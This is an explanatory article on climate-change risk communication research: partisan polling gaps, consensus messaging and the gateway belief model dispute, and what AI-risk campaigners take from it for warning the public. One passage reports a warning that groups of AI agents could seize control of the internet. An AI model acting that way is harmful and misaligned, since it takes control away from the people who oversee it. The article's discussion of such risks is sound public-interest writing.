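# Climate Risk Communication, Polarization and Lessons for AI Risk Messaging

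## The climate opinion divide and why it is compared with AI

Climate risk communication is the work of informing and warning the public about climate change. It is also a research field, in which psychologists, political scientists and pollsters have spent three decades studying which warnings have an effect. Much of that research concerns the United States, where supporters of the two main parties once held similar views of global warming and now hold very different ones. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to read this research for guidance, because they too want the public to take seriously a danger that is mostly in the future. The worst danger they describe is AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Many writers prefer the wider term existential risk, which also covers a permanent loss of human control.

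### The gap in the 1990s and now

In 1997, Gallup asked Americans when the effects of global warming would begin, and 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said they already had, according to Dunlap (2008), in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*. By 2008, the figures were 41% and 76%. In the latest poll, from March 2026, they were 28% and 82%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. More Republicans now think the effects will never happen (36%) than think they have begun.

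In 1997 the parties matched almost perfectly on that one question, but they already differed somewhat on others. Gallup's early figures, set beside those for 2026, show these differences.

| Share who say that | Early poll: Democrats / Republicans | Gap (points) | March 2026: Democrats / Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the effects of warming have begun | 46% / 47% (1997) | 1 | 82% / 28% | 54 |
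| warming will threaten them in their lifetime | 36% / 21% (1997) | 15 | 68% / 12% | 56 |
| the news exaggerates its seriousness | 23% / 34% (1997) | 11 | 3% / 71% | 68 |
| human pollution is the main cause | 72% / 52% (2001) | 20 | 90% / 28% | 62 |

Other pollsters find a similar gap, though their totals differ. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, said warming is mostly due to human activity. That gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. The gap is a little narrower on the milder question of whether temperatures are rising. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025), 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence that they are.

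Wording affects the national figure even more. Pew finds that 48% of Americans attribute warming mainly to human activity, while Gallup finds 64%. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), the National Center for Science Education's summary of a survey from Yale and George Mason universities, gives about six in ten. Pew lets people answer that they are unsure or see no solid evidence of warming, while Gallup asks them to choose between human pollution and natural changes, and nearly everyone picks one.

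Views vary within each party. Pew found that about four in ten Republicans under 30 accept that humans are the main cause of climate change, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. Among Democrats, acceptance rises with education, from 63% of those who stopped at high school to 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Around one in five Republicans accept it, whatever their level of education.

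### Polarization and sorting

Political polarization is a widening gap between the views of opposing political groups. Partisan sorting occurs when people's party and their view on an issue become more closely aligned, which can happen without views overall becoming more extreme. Sorting also widens the gap between party averages, so those averages alone cannot show how the gap arose.

In an invented example, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans each have a score from 0 to 100 for their concern about global warming.

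| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between averages | All 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 score 70, 40 score 30 (average 54) | 40 score 70, 60 score 30 (average 46) | 8 | 100 score 70, 100 score 30 |
| After sorting alone | 90 score 70, 10 score 30 (average 66) | 10 score 70, 90 score 30 (average 34) | 32 | 100 score 70, 100 score 30 |
| After each party shifts as a body | 60 score 82, 40 score 42 (average 66) | 40 score 58, 60 score 18 (average 34) | 32 | 60 score 82, 40 score 58, 40 score 42, 60 score 18 |

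The gap between the parties is 32 points in both the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, 30 unconcerned Democrats and 30 concerned Republicans have switched parties, and the country as a whole is exactly as concerned as before. The numbers would be the same if these people had kept their party and adopted its usual opinion. In the bottom row, nobody has changed party, but every Democrat's concern has risen 12 points and every Republican's has fallen 12, so 120 people now hold views more extreme than anyone held at the start.

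American opinion on the cause of warming looks much like the middle row. Dunlap's *Climate-Change Views* reports that 61% of Americans blamed human activity in 2003, and 64% do now. Over the same years the Democratic share rose from 68% to 90% and the Republican share fell from 52% to 28%. The national share who say the effects of warming have begun rose from 48% in 1997 to 61%, which sorting alone cannot explain. Gallup interviews a new sample each year, so its polls cannot show how many people changed their minds and how many changed their party.

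Political scientists disagree about how much the distinction between sorting and polarization matters. Morris Fiorina, in Stanford University's *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist*, holds that the electorate as a whole has changed little while its opinions on separate issues have lined up with party, and that this sorting has gone much further among politicians and activists than among ordinary voters. *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), a rejoinder to Fiorina, treats sorting and polarization as aspects of the same phenomenon and finds the trend across a large majority of the public. If voters have mostly sorted, many may hold a view because it came with their party, which is a different problem for anyone planning a message than a public that has grown more extreme.

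### Belief, worry, policy support and behaviour

Researchers distinguish four outcomes when they ask whether a message worked: what people believe, how much they worry, which policies they support, and what they do. Polls show that these outcomes can differ. Gallup found that 61% of Americans think the effects of warming have begun, but only 45% expect it to threaten them or their way of life. Among Republicans, 28% think the effects have begun and 6% worry a great deal.

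Policy support can be much higher than both. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a report by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found that 56% of conservative Republican voters backed regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, though only 11% thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans support American participation in international climate efforts. So a gap of 50 or 60 points on the cause of warming does not mean an equal gap on every climate policy.

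Fewer voters act on global warming than support climate policy or say they would act. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 77% of all registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide and 31% said they would contact an official about global warming if asked, but only 10% had done so in the past year.

### How researchers test a message

Researchers measure the effect of a message with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the message. Polls cannot show this effect, because people who have heard many climate warnings differ in other ways from people who have heard few.

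*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 59,440 participants in 63 countries. A follow-up on a slightly smaller sample, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, describes the procedure. Each participant received one of 11 interventions or, in the control group, read a literary passage. All participants then rated their agreement with four statements, such as that human activities are causing climate change, from 0 to 100, and their support for nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes. Finally, they could choose to do a dull task, searching sets of numbers for particular combinations, to have trees planted. The task serves as a proxy for behaviour because it takes effort.

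According to the abstract of *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, no intervention worked best on every outcome. Making climate change seem less remote raised belief the most (2.3%), writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most (2.6%), and arousing negative emotion raised willingness to share information the most (12.1%). No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. The gains came largely from people who were not already climate sceptics. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* reports similarly mixed results for three messages about what other people do or think. None raised belief, one raised policy support, and one that called on people to work together lowered tree planting.

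Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose a message raises scores on a 100-point scale by 0.1 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is 25 points. The effect is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points, enough to raise an average from 60 to 62.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message would score higher than 54% of the control group instead of 50%. With 5,000 people in each group, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than one point, so researchers can be quite sure that an effect this small isn't due to chance. The same average effect could occur if everyone moved by 2.5 points or if one person in ten moved by 25 points and the rest didn't move.

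Some studies also ask how a message works, usually through mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another occurs through a third. A researcher might tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree, and find that their estimate of scientific agreement rises by 10 points and their own belief in human-caused warming by 2.5. If each extra point of perceived agreement goes with 0.2 points of belief, the researcher would attribute 10 × 0.2 = 2 points of the change to perceived agreement and the other half point to something else. The 0.2 is the least reliable figure because the researcher randomly assigned the message but not people's estimates of agreement, so another factor, such as trust in scientists, may have raised both the estimate and the belief.

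### Why people who warn about AI study the climate record

*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay for people who work on AI risk, starts from the observation that opinion on climate change split even though it looks like an ideal universal cause. It argues that the appeal to save the planet for everyone's children did not prevent this once the remedies threatened particular industries and resembled the regulation and international coordination that the left already wanted. (A separate body of evidence addresses whether organized campaigns caused the split.) The essay advises people who warn about AI to cultivate allies in both parties and keep quiet in public about unrelated causes. One commenter found the argument too simple, noting that supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK divide about evenly over climate action, and suggested that AI might instead split nationalists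 from internationalists.

Others draw different lessons from the same history. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends spending years building organizations and their relationships with people in power. Welborn (2026), in *How to Worry About AI*, reposted the opening of an essay by Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer who thinks catastrophism was itself the mistake. Cass accepts that neither risk is a hoax, but he says the fight between catastrophism and complacency crowded out pragmatic answers to climate change and is now doing the same with AI. He adds that his way of thinking would serve him badly if cataclysm really were near.

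On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump called the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax and likened it to warnings about climate change, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reported.

### Likenesses and differences between the two risks

Experts warn that climate change and AI could both do very large harm, some of it in the future, and the remedies for both would cost an industry money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that both problems cross borders, so a country that acts alone bears the cost while others carry on as before. Industry resistance is already visible in AI. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe an executive order of December 2025 that directed the federal government to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, which suited industry lobbyists who wanted no constraints. The two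 debates also use similar language. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren notes that both centre on a point of no return, which for the climate means tipping points and for AI means the moment when systems begin to improve themselves.

The differences between climate change and AI are at least as important as the similarities when applying lessons from one to the other. Experts agree far less about AI. Almost all climate scientists say that human activity is the main cause of global warming, whereas AI professionals vary widely in the benefits, harms and extreme outcomes they expect, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). This is partly because climate scientists can measure warming that has already happened, while an AI takeover would be a new kind of event.

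AI also moves faster than climate change. Gallup asks people whether warming will threaten them within their lifetime. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps six months (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). A forecast that short can be proved wrong while people still remember it. It also leaves little time to build organizations patiently, as Second Thoughts recommends.

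Another difference, which Amodei's remark illustrates, is that some of the loudest warnings come from companies that make the product. This could lend the warnings weight, since he was asking his own industry to slow down, but it also gives listeners a reason for suspicion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, grants that scary stories sell, but replies that academics with no stake in the companies have also moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

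Finally, AI has no long partisan history. In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders recalls his February 2026 judgement that the mass public had not yet sorted into hardened camps for and against AI, as it has on climate or abortion. He still expects AI to be drawn into existing party divisions, as trade and immigration were. Bregman sees denial of AI's power as a failing of the left, whereas climate denial was a failing of the right, but Trump, a Republican president, made dismissive remarks about AI in September. It is therefore less obvious which party will be more worried about AI than it was for climate by 2008.

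## Rival views on how to warn the public of a grave risk

The lessons AI campaigners take from climate change depend on which climate communicators they have read. Researchers, journalists and activists have offered at least six kinds of advice on how to warn the public. Some of it can be combined, since a group can publicize how many scientists agree and also choose its speakers carefully. But the advice rests on different explanations of why people fail to respond, and some of it conflicts.

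### Publicize expert agreement

Cook, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Consensus Handbook* that, because people rely on experts, the public should be told how strongly climate scientists agree. Studies find that 90 to 100% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and several put the figure at 97%. When the handbook came out, the public's average guess was about 67%, and only 13% of Americans knew that the figure was above 90%. People who think scientists are still arguing have a sensible reason to wait. According to the gateway belief model (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), correcting this mistake changes people's own beliefs and worry, which in turn raise support for action.

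Opponents of climate policy worked from the same premise years earlier. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute and its allies planned to recruit a few scientists to raise doubts about climate science with news organizations. The political strategist Frank Luntz told Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty, warning that voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled.

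Cook and colleagues recommend consensus messaging, which means telling people how many experts agree. They advise communicators to give the number simply and often, through many speakers the public trusts, and to warn people in advance about tricks such as petitions signed by people with no expertise in climate science. They also advise communicators to decline to debate whether humans cause warming and offer to debate solutions instead. Some critics say the message will antagonize conservatives. Cook and colleagues reply that people can change their minds about what scientists think more easily than they can give up a worldview.

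On this view, someone warning about AI should find out how many AI researchers fear a catastrophe and, if the number is high, publicize it. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's essay for people who work on AI safety, points out that climate advocates spent years building a scientific consensus that reassured policymakers, and that there may not be time to do the same for AI. The campaigner was encouraged when the people who wrote two prominent AI scenarios, who disagree about the long term, met and found a good deal of common ground. Publicizing such agreement might help more than arguing over when artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) will arrive. But the campaigner thinks the 97% figure was a weak message to the public, because it did little to connect climate change with people's daily lives.

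### Keep belief from becoming a badge

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, points out that Americans do not divide politically over many risks, such as medical x-rays and artificial sweeteners, though they understand the science behind these no better than climate science. Half of them think antibiotics kill viruses, but they still go to the doctor and take what she prescribes. In *What is the “science of science communication”?*, Kahan (2015) argues that people are good at working out who knows what, mostly by watching others like themselves, and that this usually leads every group to the same sound answer. This process fails when positions on a factual question become "badges of loyalty" to opposing groups.

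Kahan explains the climate case through incentives. He points out in *Making Climate-Science Communication Evidence-based* that an ordinary person's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, since one vote or purchase is too small to matter. But if she disagrees with her friends and colleagues about it, she could lose their regard or even her job. It is therefore rational for her to believe what her group believes, though it is bad for the country when everyone does the same. This is part of Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit their groups' values. The theory contradicts the information deficit model, which assumes that people reject a scientific finding because they lack knowledge of it. It also leads Kahan to doubt that announcing a consensus will settle anything, because he thinks people judge who counts as an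 expert by what the expert concludes.

So Kahan recommends letting people accept the science without joining the other side. His example is Southeast Florida, where four counties adopted a climate plan with more than 100 measures although their residents disagreed about the cause of warming as much as other Americans did. Officials asked what the region should do about its practical needs and never asked residents to settle the cause. Local businesses and homeowners' associations showed by their own conduct that they trusted the science. Kahan declines to turn this into a script ("I refuse to answer") because far more strategies sound plausible than work. He wants communicators to test their own ideas in the field, with researchers measuring the results. He also thinks the national dispute can spread to local politics, as it did in North Carolina, where the legislature restricted state planners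 to historical data on sea level.

Like *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, by the research group AI Impacts, urges the AI safety movement to keep quiet about unrelated issues. It recommends local issues because they produce partnerships across party lines. It also advises campaigners to separate their factual claims from their policy proposals, since a listener who dislikes the proposal may otherwise dismiss the facts. Staying nonpartisan may be hard, however. *The current AI strategic landscape* describes AI as almost inevitably becoming a left-right issue. It looks for arguments that would interest the right, but its author has no interest in pretending to be conservative.

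### Work on politicians and organized interests

Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, attribute changes in public opinion mainly to party leaders. The public does not read routine scientific analyses. People learn from the news where the politicians they trust stand, and interpret events accordingly. Political scientists call a signal of which side holds which position a party cue. News coverage also has its own influence, but Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, argue that coverage largely follows politicians and the economy, and that giving the public scientific information does nothing to raise concern. In *Robert Brulle*, Brulle told Breslow (2012) that he also blames an organized countermovement, active since the late 1980s, for the world's failure to act.

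If Brulle and Jenkins are right, a campaign that only educates the public is aimed at the wrong people. They want communication to serve a political strategy of mobilization and activism, because they do not expect a better explanation to persuade the opposing economic interests.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, also think that the public follows politicians, but they argue that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change in reaction to what leading Democrats said. If they are right, recruiting famous allies from only one party could harm a campaign.

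This is close to what AI Impacts calls its most important advice, to make alliances in both parties. It faults environmentalists for backing Al Gore as he rose from the House of Representatives to the vice-presidency without also courting rising Republicans, and for giving up on the right too soon. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. Gore might have made his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger. AI Impacts also advises against risking bad defeats. The failed energy tax of 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected, made it easier for opponents to rally. AI Impacts concedes that drawing lessons from the history of one movement is risky.

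Dahlgren also puts politics first, suspecting that climate change and AI risk both lack political will more than technical solutions. Felix De Simone began his career in environmental policy and now organizes for PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that climate campaigners learned not to trust companies or let them set the narrative, whereas some people in AI safety still regard certain AI companies as the good guys.

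### Say plainly how bad it could be

Catastrophic framing, or doom framing, presents a risk chiefly through its worst outcomes. Those who use it would say that a softened warning misleads people. The journalist David Wallace-Wells thought people were not frightened enough of climate change. His 2017 magazine article *The Uninhabitable Earth*, later a book, described what warming could do under the worst forecasts, partly because he thought scientists' caution had left the public unable to imagine it. Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement that began in Britain in 2018, made "tell the truth" its first demand of government and blocked roads and bridges to press it. Both assumed that complacency is a bigger obstacle than despair, and that people who grasp the danger will demand a response to match.

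The computer scientist Erik Hoel recommended the same course for AI in 2023. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he wrote that activism was the correct move in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan to solve climate change. He summed up what works for climate activists as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". In *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a writer with experience of the climate movement doubts that petitions and open letters will be enough and wants campaigners to consider direct action if the threat grows more likely.

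Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, also calls for a mass movement and cites climate activism as evidence that public pressure moves governments. He credits Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion with helping to make the 2015 Paris Agreement possible, but both began in 2018, so this example fails. Wilson adds that he does not want to spread panic, so a mass movement and a frightening message need not go together. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, also rejects doom messages but argues that a broad movement is what AI safety most lacks. It says climate advocates waited too long for a disaster to bring about change. By its account, Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to too little change for the size of the problem because nobody could sustain the pressure once the news moved on.

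Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks AI safety is a poor cause for a movement. Useful policies change as the technology does, and a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht also worries that a movement could discredit support that already exists. He argues that 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws because public opposition looked genuine, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if activists had visibly organized it.

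Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more hopeful about confrontation. She told Transformer that it can draw attention to an issue and help moderates, as when the public disliked Insulate Britain's roadblocks but heard much more about home insulation. But violence can bring down a whole movement. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but he doubts that it could do so with AI.

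### Avoid doom and stress what can be done

The climate scientist Michael Mann criticized Wallace-Wells's article when it appeared. In *The New Climate War* (2021) he argues that people who believe catastrophe is inevitable end up as inactive as people who deny the problem, and he asks communicators to convey both urgency and agency. Another climate scientist, Katharine Hayhoe, recommends in *Saving Us* (2021) starting with something speaker and listener both care about, then talking about solutions. Both think that people avoid the subject when they are frightened and see no useful response. Psychologists who study fear appeals (messages that stress a threat to change attitudes or behaviour) call what is missing in such cases efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out.

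Climate change suits this argument because its harm grows gradually and it is never too late to prevent some of it. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes what happened when campaigners forgot this. Many people came to see the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, advocates had to explain quickly that they had not lost. The campaigner fears that the AI debate's fixation on when artificial general intelligence will arrive will cause the same problem, and suggests looking for preparations that would help under any forecast. One candidate is adaptation, or limiting the damage that advanced AI does once it exists. Climate advocates long treated adaptation as surrender, and the campaigner now thinks they were wrong. *Second Thoughts* likewise calls panic a poor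 strategy.

This advice fits extinction risk less well. Someone who thinks a single loss of control could kill everyone cannot promise that every small effort will save something, only that it may lower the odds. Listeners also need something they can do. Michael Trazzi, whose tactics resemble Extinction Rebellion's, emphasizes this kind of efficacy. He went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and told Transformer that the task is less to convince people than to tell them they have a voice and can use it with their representatives.

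### Fit the message to the audience

Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication programme, holds that the public is not a single audience. His team divides Americans into groups with similar beliefs, from the alarmed to the dismissive, so that communicators can fit messages to each group. This is called audience segmentation. The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer say that liberals and conservatives give weight to different moral concerns, and that campaigners tend to argue from their own. They advise campaigners to appeal to the listener's moral concerns instead. This means changing the frame, the aspect of an issue that a message selects and stresses. The speaker also matters, because people may accept a message from a neighbour or a pastor that they would reject from an activist.

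In Mongabay's *New book offers tips to translate climate science into political gains* (2026), the book's author, who lives in a conservative, rural part of Virginia, finds that people there respond to conversations about what climate change means for them and their area. For years, activists had mainly told them not to fly, eat meat or drive trucks.

In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist with over ten years in the climate field proposes building an AI version of Climate Outreach. This British charity sorts the public into seven groups by their values, works out what moves each group and whom it trusts, and gives away the results along with training. The specialist thinks AI safety is roughly where the climate field was before that work existed, and that the biggest gap is in training doctors, scientists and religious leaders to reach sceptical adults. The specialist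 expects the proposal to have only modest effects.

Several writers have already decided how to frame AI risk for the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and want communicators to talk about concrete harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against opening with extinction. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which job loss was the most common concern (64% of people) and rogue AI the least common (27%). It also includes a campaigner's observation that the loudest applause at a recent UN meeting on AI went to a call for action on AI's effects on children.

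Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a long-standing fear that everyday concerns such as job loss could push extinction off the legislative agenda. It suggests that these concerns may instead help put extinction on the agenda, since job loss and mass surveillance are connected to worries about humans gradually losing control. AI Impacts' warning about unrelated causes is a reason for caution, because each new concern brings allies with their own commitments. Leicht would leave such issues to separate, narrow organizations, and he admires Encode, a youth group that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material.

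### The factual questions in dispute

All six accounts are plausible, which is what worries Kahan. Psychology offers so many mechanisms, he writes, that an imaginative writer can use them to explain almost any public conflict. Choosing between the accounts requires evidence on these questions:

- Does learning that scientists agree change what people believe and which policies they support? Cook and colleagues expect that it does, Kahan expects people to discount experts who contradict their group, and Brulle expects little from information of any kind.
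- Do people reject evidence mainly because they have been misinformed, or mainly to keep their standing in a group? Cook and colleagues accept that both happen but suspect that information matters more.
- Did politicians and organized campaigns divide the public, or did they follow a division that was already there? Countries where climate opinion divides less by party may help to answer this.
- Do catastrophic warnings lead people to act or to give up, and does the answer depend on whether the warning comes with something to do?
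- How common is despair about the climate? If few people feel hopeless, or if hopeless people act anyway, Mann's objection loses much of its force.
- Do frames and messengers chosen for one audience change minds outside an experiment, and do the changes last?

Even firm findings about climate messaging would leave some questions about AI messaging open. Consensus messaging may not suit a field whose experts disagree as much as AI's do. Advice on how to avoid a partisan split applies only if one has not already begun. A warning that AI could kill everyone may also affect people differently from a warning about a hotter planet.

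## Whether learning that scientists agree changes minds

People who hear that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming usually raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, often by more than 10 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether these people also change their own beliefs about the climate, and whether they then support more action on climate change.

### Where the 97% figure comes from

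Several teams found roughly the same level of scientific agreement using different methods. Oreskes read the abstracts of 928 papers for *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004) and found none that rejected human-caused warming. Doran and Zimmerman surveyed earth scientists for *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009). Of the 77 active climate specialists who answered their question about causes, 75 (97%) called human activity a significant cause of rising temperatures. In the best-known study, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues sorted almost 12,000 abstracts by their position on the cause of warming. About two-thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest endorsed human causation.

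Critics object to leaving out the two-thirds of papers that took no position. But a paper on melting glaciers has little reason to restate why the planet is warming, and when the team asked scientists to classify their own papers, 97% of those that took a position again agreed that humans are the cause. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) report in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* that reviews of the literature now find between 97% and 99.9% agreement. All these figures cover only whether humans are warming the planet, not how bad the warming will be or what governments should do about it.

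### The gateway belief model as a chain of regressions

In the gateway belief model of van der Linden and colleagues, a message about scientific agreement first corrects a person's estimate of that agreement. The higher estimate strengthens her belief that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and makes her worry more. Those beliefs and that worry then raise her support for action. Since the message mentions no policy, the model predicts only a small, indirect effect on support.

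The 2015 experiment tested this on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey. In between, ten groups saw the statement that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, each in a different form, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor. A control group read unrelated news. Van der Linden and colleagues merged the ten message groups into one for their analysis.

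The model is a chain of five regressions, each of which estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, when another rises by one unit. In the table, M is 1 for people who saw the message and 0 for the control group. The other letters are changes in a person's answers during the survey, on a scale from 0 to 100. The equations omit the constants, which represent change that would have happened anyway.

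| Change in | Equation | Result for someone who saw the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement (A) | A = 12.8 × M | 12.8 points |
| Belief that the climate is changing (B) | B = 0.12 × A | 1.54 |
| Belief that humans are the cause (H) | H = 0.15 × A | 1.92 |
| Worry (W) | W = 0.07 × A + 0.07 × B + 0.13 × H | 0.90 + 0.11 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Support for action (S) | S = 0.08 × B + 0.08 × H + 0.19 × W | 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.51 |

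A gain of almost 13 points at the first step shrinks to half a point at the last, because each step passes on only a fraction of the change before it. Nearly half of the effect on support for action comes through worry.

The final question, whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, was also easy to agree with because it mentioned no tax, law or cost.

### Kahan's objection and the reply

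In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had not shown what van der Linden and colleagues claimed. Their paper gave average answers before and after the message, but for every question except the one on scientific agreement, those averages combined the message groups with the control group. Kahan separated the groups and found that people who saw the message moved 2.5 points further than the control group on whether the climate is changing, 3.9 on human causes, 2.8 on worry and 2.1 on support for action. Only the differences on human causes and worry were statistically significant, and he considered even those trivial.

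He also objected to the chain itself. M appears only in the first equation, and the other four describe how changes in one opinion went along with changes in another across the whole sample, including people who never saw the message. This is the usual weakness of mediation analysis. The researchers randomly assigned the message but not people's estimates of scientific agreement, so something else could have raised all of a person's answers together.

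Kahan had doubts about the questions too. Nearly a third of the people who had just read "97%" answered 97% when asked how many scientists agree, and some may have been repeating the number. The question on human causes began by asking people to assume that climate change is happening, so someone who thinks it isn't could give a high answer without changing her mind.

In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that the control group was too small for Kahan's comparisons, with 115 people against 989 who saw a message. A different test did find an effect on support for action. In the message group, 40% of people changed by more than the median amount, compared with 21% of the control group. They said they had originally included direct paths from the message to every other opinion, but dropped them because they explained nothing further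 once the model included the estimate of agreement. They also argued that a message can have an indirect effect even when its total effect is too small to detect. In response to the objection that people were repeating the number they had been shown, they cited an experiment by Graham Dixon in which an unrelated high number did not change estimates of scientific agreement.

The 2015 experiment cannot show which of them is right about the size of the effect. It found a difference of 2.1 points in support for action, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or more than four points. The half-point effect that the chain implies is far too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

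Kahan's argument about causes is stronger. Van der Linden and his colleagues measured how much each person changed, which removes differences that existed before the survey but not other influences that might change several opinions at once. They later acknowledged that proving the last link would take separate experiments that change beliefs and worry independently. Kerr and Wilson (2018) went a little further in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, telling some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree and others that 63% do. They too found that changes in perceived consensus statistically accounted for changes in belief, but they could randomly assign only the messages.

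*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that messages about the medical consensus on vaccines raised people's estimates of agreement by around 10 points. People who perceived more agreement also supported vaccination more, but the study found no evidence that perceiving more agreement caused them to support it more.

### Larger experiments

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, split evenly between a message group and a control group. To disguise the purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They told participants they would see a statement picked at random from a large database of media statements, but everyone in the message group saw the 97% statement. This time the message group moved further than the control group on every outcome, including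 support for action, by more than chance would explain.

Kahan had objected in advance that a big enough sample will make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that readers should look at the size of the effects, but that size depends on how it is calculated. The published figures divide each difference by how widely people's changes in opinion varied during the survey. The more common method divides by how widely the opinions themselves vary, which is a larger number, so the effects come out smaller. The third column below shows the effects calculated the more common way, using the paper's averages and standard deviations. The last column gives the results of the 27-country test by Većkalov and colleagues.

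| Outcome | US replication, as published | US replication, relative to the spread of opinions | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that warming is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Compared this way, the two experiments had closely matching results for every step after the first. In the American study, the effect on support for action was 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

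Van der Linden and colleagues think effects of this kind still matter. Their participants read a single sentence once, and it was not about policy. They calculate that an effect of 0.15 would raise public support from 50% to about 54%, and smaller shifts have decided elections. Converted the same way, their published result for support for action is a gain of a little over two percentage points. That would be a worthwhile gain from one sentence if it lasted and if nobody contradicted the message.

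Većkalov and colleagues tested whether the American results hold elsewhere, with 10,527 people on six continents. About a third saw the usual 97% message and a third saw a control message. The rest saw the 97% figure and were also told that 88% of surveyed authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN body that assesses climate science) consider climate change a crisis. The 97% message raised estimates of scientific agreement in every country, though by different amounts, and slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it. There was weak evidence that it had no direct effect on support for action.

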